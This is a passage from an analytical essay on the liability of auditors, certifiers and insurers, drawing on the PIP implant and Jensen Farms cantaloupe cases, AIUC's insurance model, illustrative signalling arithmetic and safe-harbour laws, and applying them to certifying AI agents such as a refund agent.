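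PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, sets out the evidence. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but never faked purchases of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department from November 2004, and they told investigators that checking raw-material supplies was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so auditors would have found it on a surprise visit.

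TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants, and that PIP gave its auditors extensive false documents. The criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud. The company could still have been careless, because an auditor deceived by a fraudster may also have failed to make an obvious check.

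TÜV Rheinland also argued in court that PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. If so, records of harm would not have revealed the problem for seven years, and only a check of the product or its ingredients could have. Similarly, records of harm would not reveal a weakness in an AI agent that no attacker has found yet.

### A duty that begins with suspicion

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 after having her implants removed. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had to do. *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps once there is evidence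 that a device may not comply. The court added that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left each country's law to determine when patients can claim compensation.

If certifiers have a duty to act only when they have evidence of a problem, they could benefit from not looking for one. The French courts largely closed this gap by counting what the auditors should have noticed. They treated the mismatch between gel purchases and implants as an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit, whether or not the auditors had seen it.

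The case against TÜV Rheinland took years. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In another case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, but rejected the claims of 6,205 others whose documents didn't show that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

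In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties, but it cancelled the compensation award. The lower court had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The compensation question went to an appeal court in Lyon, which doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

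Other claimants have won larger sums in French courts. Thirteen victims won an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers, cited in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant scandal* (2024) reports that another court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, though TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further Cour de cassation rulings from 2024 under which a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections it should have made. Courts in Germany, Belgium, Italy and Spain have dismissed such claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*.

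### How much the PIP judgments deter

The sums are large enough to matter to a certifier. If all 13,456 women eventually received €16,555 each, the total would be about €223 million, far more than anyone earns from auditing one manufacturer. But the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of breach more than 18 years after the audit that should have revealed the mismatch. A manager who discounts future costs by 5% a year would value a euro due in 18 years at 42 cents today, and would probably retire before it was due. The risk also depends heavily on which country's courts hear the claims.

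Nobody seems to know whether the French rulings made other certifiers more careful. The EU's newer medical-device rules require a surprise audit at least once every five years, so any improvement may be due to regulation. A researcher could compare how often certifiers suspended certificates before and after 2018, both for devices sold mainly in France and for devices sold mainly in Germany. A rise only for the French-market devices would suggest that liability had an effect.

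PIP's own insurer did little to prevent the fraud or pay for it. Allianz insured the company from 2005 to 2010, apparently without discovering the gel. After claims came in, it tried to cancel the policy because PIP had lied. A French court made it pay but capped the cover at €3 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Spread over 13,456 women, that is €223 each. Patients abroad may get nothing, since Allianz argued that the policy covered only France. DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants* reports that the EU's court ruled against a German claimant in 2020.

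Allianz had little reason to pay for its own inspections because it had so little at stake. An insurer that caps its cover for AI agents at a small fraction of the possible harm would have an equally weak incentive to inspect them.

### The melon farm that scored 96%

The auditor at Jensen Farms, an American melon grower, recorded some of the danger but still gave a high score. The farm's distributor had asked for an audit, and Primus Labs, a food-safety company, won the contract and subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety. On 25 July 2011, Bio Food Safety's auditor scored the packing plant at 96% and rated it "superior", according to Marler's *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*. The first illness followed within days. At least 147 people fell ill with listeriosis, a bacterial infection, and 33 died.

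The farm had washed its melons with chlorinated water in 2010 but stopped in 2011. The auditor noted on the front page of the audit that the plant used no antimicrobial wash, according to a congressional investigation reported in Food Engineering, a trade magazine. The auditor also found wooden packing tables, no hot water for washing hands, and doors left open during work. An adviser to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later called the audit "seriously deficient in its inspection and findings", according to Agostinelli, who writes for a food-law website.

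A high total score can hide a dangerous failure. With 100 equally weighted items, a plant that fails only the four most critical to safety still scores 96%. A standard can prevent this by making certain faults an automatic failure. An AI certification scheme might do the same for an agent that pays refunds above its limit.

The growers pleaded guilty to criminal charges and sued Primus Labs. They claimed that the subcontracted auditor had given them bad advice (van Laack, 2013, *Jensen Farms Sues Auditor PrimusLabs*). They then transferred their claim to the 64 victims (*Marler*, The Produce News). This matters for certification in general because a certifier's client has a contract with it and the victims usually don't. If the client goes bankrupt or settles with the victims, it can transfer its right to sue to them. But the victims would then probably be bound by any limits on liability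 the client had agreed to.

Victims also sued the auditor directly in several states. Carvajal (2014), in *FSMA and Auditor Liability*, concluded from the early decisions that food companies should think carefully about how they conduct and use audits. No final judgment seems to have established what the auditor owed.

The hardest point to prove is that an honest audit would have changed anything. Marler, a lawyer who represented 46 of the victims, argues in *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe* that the melons would never have been shipped if the farm had failed its audit. That is plausible, since the distributor had demanded the audit. But the farm might instead have cleaned up, passed a second audit a week later and shipped the melons anyway. Audit companies respond that they carry out only the type of audit the customer orders.

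Auditors already faced the threat of negligence suits in 2011, and it didn't prevent this flawed audit. But one outbreak can't show how many other audits the threat improved, because nobody hears about the outbreaks that strict auditors prevent. A better test would be whether food auditors failed more plants after the suits began. Liability seems more promising here than in the PIP case, because the auditor had already seen several of the faults and could have avoided the error at almost no cost.

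### AIUC as certifier and insurer

AIUC's founders argue that the company can't afford to certify leniently, because it also insures AI agents and would have to pay the resulting claims. The strength of this argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself bears. A company can sell policies on behalf of another insurer that pays most or all of the claims.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIUC earns $50,000 in fees by passing a weak agent, and that the weakness adds $100,000 to expected claims. If AIUC pays every claim, it loses $50,000. If another insurer pays 90% of each claim, AIUC pays only $10,000 and keeps $40,000. AIUC also has less incentive to be strict if many certified vendors don't buy insurance. If only 30% do, passing a weak agent costs AIUC an expected $30,000, even if it pays every claim in full. The finance director could therefore ask who underwrites the policy,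 what share of losses AIUC keeps, and whether the vendor is insured.

An insurer can also accept a risky agent and charge the vendor more. That is sensible insurance, but a customer who sees only the certificate won't know that the vendor pays three times the usual premium. The certificate would be more informative if it included the premium, or at least a risk band.

A policy's exclusions matter as much as its limit. In *Insuring the Fallback*, a theoretical paper on insurance and AI, Bauer (2026) reports that insurers began to offer policies specifically for AI in 2025 and 2026, with limits in the tens of millions per organisation. General liability policies, however, began to exclude generative AI in January 2026, so a vendor that relies on its ordinary policy may have no cover for its agent's mistakes. An AI policy could still exclude theft by deception, as the free Cyber Essentials policy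 does, and the AI insurer would then have no financial reason to test whether someone posing as a store manager can get a refund.

A vendor's liability insurance may not cover a customer's full loss, even if the policy limit is high. The insurance pays what the vendor legally owes, and software contracts often cap that at a year's fees. If a customer pays $60,000 a year under such a contract and criminals steal $400,000 from it, the customer bears $340,000 of the loss. Raising the contract's cap would help the customer more than raising the policy limit.

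Claims data could show whether the model works, but none seem to be public for certified agents. Early figures will also provide little evidence. If 200 insured agents each have a 1% chance of a claim per year, the insurer expects two claims a year. If the true risk is twice that, it would still get two or fewer claims in 24% of years. An insurer that covers only certified agents also can't compare them with uncertified ones, and the 92% reduction in claims attributed to Cyber Essentials shows that a ratio of claims alone is weak evidence. AIUC could instead publish claims by test score. If agents that barely passed had no more claims than those that passed easily, its tests would probably be measuring the wrong things.

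Because AIUC wants to sell certificates, it could also choose requirements that help them sell over requirements that prevent losses. The insurer that bears the losses could limit this conflict of interest by retesting a random tenth of the agents that pass and refusing to cover new agents if too many fail.

### Insurers that audit and insurers that don't

A vendor can also show that its agent is safe by promising to pay for the agent's mistakes. The promise costs a careful vendor less because it expects to pay less often. Bauer models a professional firm that uses AI and makes such a promise, with an insurer backing part of it, and asks whether the insurance weakens the signal.

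The same arithmetic applies to the refund agent. Suppose a careful vendor has a 2% chance each year of having to pay and a careless one has a 10% chance. Each promises $3m, of which it would pay $1.2m and its insurer $1.8m. The vendor's own share costs the careful vendor $24,000 a year on average and the careless one $120,000. The $96,000 difference discourages a careless vendor from making the same promise.

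If the insurer doesn't check which vendor is careful, it charges both the same premium, so its $1.8m adds nothing to the difference. If it audits and always identifies the careless vendor, it charges each the expected loss plus, say, a 25% markup. The premiums are then $45,000 and $225,000, and the total difference rises to $276,000. In general, when the vendor promises all that it and the insurer can pay,

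difference in cost = g × (W + (1 + m)qK)

where g is the gap in the chance of paying (here 8 percentage points), W is the vendor's own money, K is the insurer's, m is the markup and q is the chance that the audit reveals which kind of vendor it is. With q at zero, raising K from $1.8m to $100m leaves the difference at $96,000.

An insured promise can therefore be informative even if the insurer doesn't audit, if the vendor has its own money at risk. The insurer's money adds information only if the insurer audits. The director should ask how much of a loss the vendor would pay before its insurance starts.

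Under class rating, an insurer charges every vendor in an industry the same premium. If half the vendors are careful, the expected loss on the insurer's share averages $108,000 across all vendors but is $36,000 for a careful one. The careful vendor therefore pays an extra $72,000, before any markup, to subsidise careless ones. This makes the promise worthwhile only for larger contracts. In Bauer's illustrative scenario, the careful firm keeps 49% of its gain from certification under class rating without an audit, and 97% with a perfect audit.

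In this model, an insurer wouldn't audit unless someone else paid for it, because audits cost money and, under class rating, would end the overcharge that the insurer profits from. Bauer suggests a policy that discloses how thoroughly the insurer checks and prices the checking separately from the cover, but says no such product exists yet. AIUC-1 comes close if the insurer that bears the losses uses the test results to set premiums.

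The scenario's numbers are not estimates, and real insurers may refuse bad vendors outright. But researchers could test the theory by offering buyers hypothetical contracts. If it is right, buyers will pay more for a vendor's insured promise when they know that the insurer audits. If they value a $10m policy equally whether or not anyone has examined the vendor, they are treating the insurer's size as evidence of the vendor's care.

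### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces a firm's liability if the firm met a recognised standard. Supporters say this gives firms a reason to adopt good controls before anything goes wrong, and clarifies what the law requires when courts have little experience with AI. Critics say it weakens the pressure to prevent harm, leaves victims uncompensated and protects firms that have a certificate but lack good controls.

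Either side can be right, depending on what the firm has to prove. Suppose a vendor has a 10% chance each year of an $800,000 theft from its customers, who have an even chance of winning full compensation. Working controls cost $34,000 a year and cut the chance of a theft to 2%. A certificate costs $5,000, and a careless auditor would grant it without the controls. The vendor then chooses whatever costs it least:

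| Rule | Vendor's choice | Vendor's yearly cost | Customers' uncompensated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No safe harbour** | No controls | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **The certificate is enough** | Certificate without controls | $5,000 | $80,000 |
| **The vendor must prove that its controls were working** | Certificate and controls | $39,000 | $16,000 |

In this example, the strict version helps everyone, while the lenient version doubles customers' uncompensated losses. The lenient version also makes a certificate more valuable to vendors that would shop for a careless auditor.

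A safe harbour can't motivate a vendor that faces little liability. If customers had only a 25% chance of winning, the vendor's expected liability would be $20,000, so the vendor wouldn't spend $39,000 to avoid it.

Existing American laws mostly resemble the strict version. Since 2018, Ohio businesses sued by customers over a data breach have had a defence if they followed a written security programme in line with a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family. They have to show that they complied, but they don't need a certificate. Several other states have passed similar laws, so researchers could compare breaches in states with and without them. The Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence against the state's attorney general if they find a violation themselves, for example through adversarial testing. This defence rewards companies for looking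 for faults, which certification doesn't necessarily do. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, was closer to the lenient version, because certification by a state-approved private body would itself have given AI developers a defence against injury claims.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive still covers software and applies from 9 December 2026, so Bauer goes a little too far in concluding that Europe now depends on private contracts and insurance to reward careful firms. But that directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a company that lost money to a fake store manager.

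To recover that loss, the finance director would have to rely on the terms she had negotiated. She could ask the vendor for a higher cap on its liability, and the certifier for a reliance letter, which would allow her company to rely on the report and set out how much the certifier would owe if the report was negligent. A certifier that refuses, or limits its liability to its fee, may have good commercial reasons, but she would know how little liability it would accept for its statement about the $100 limit.
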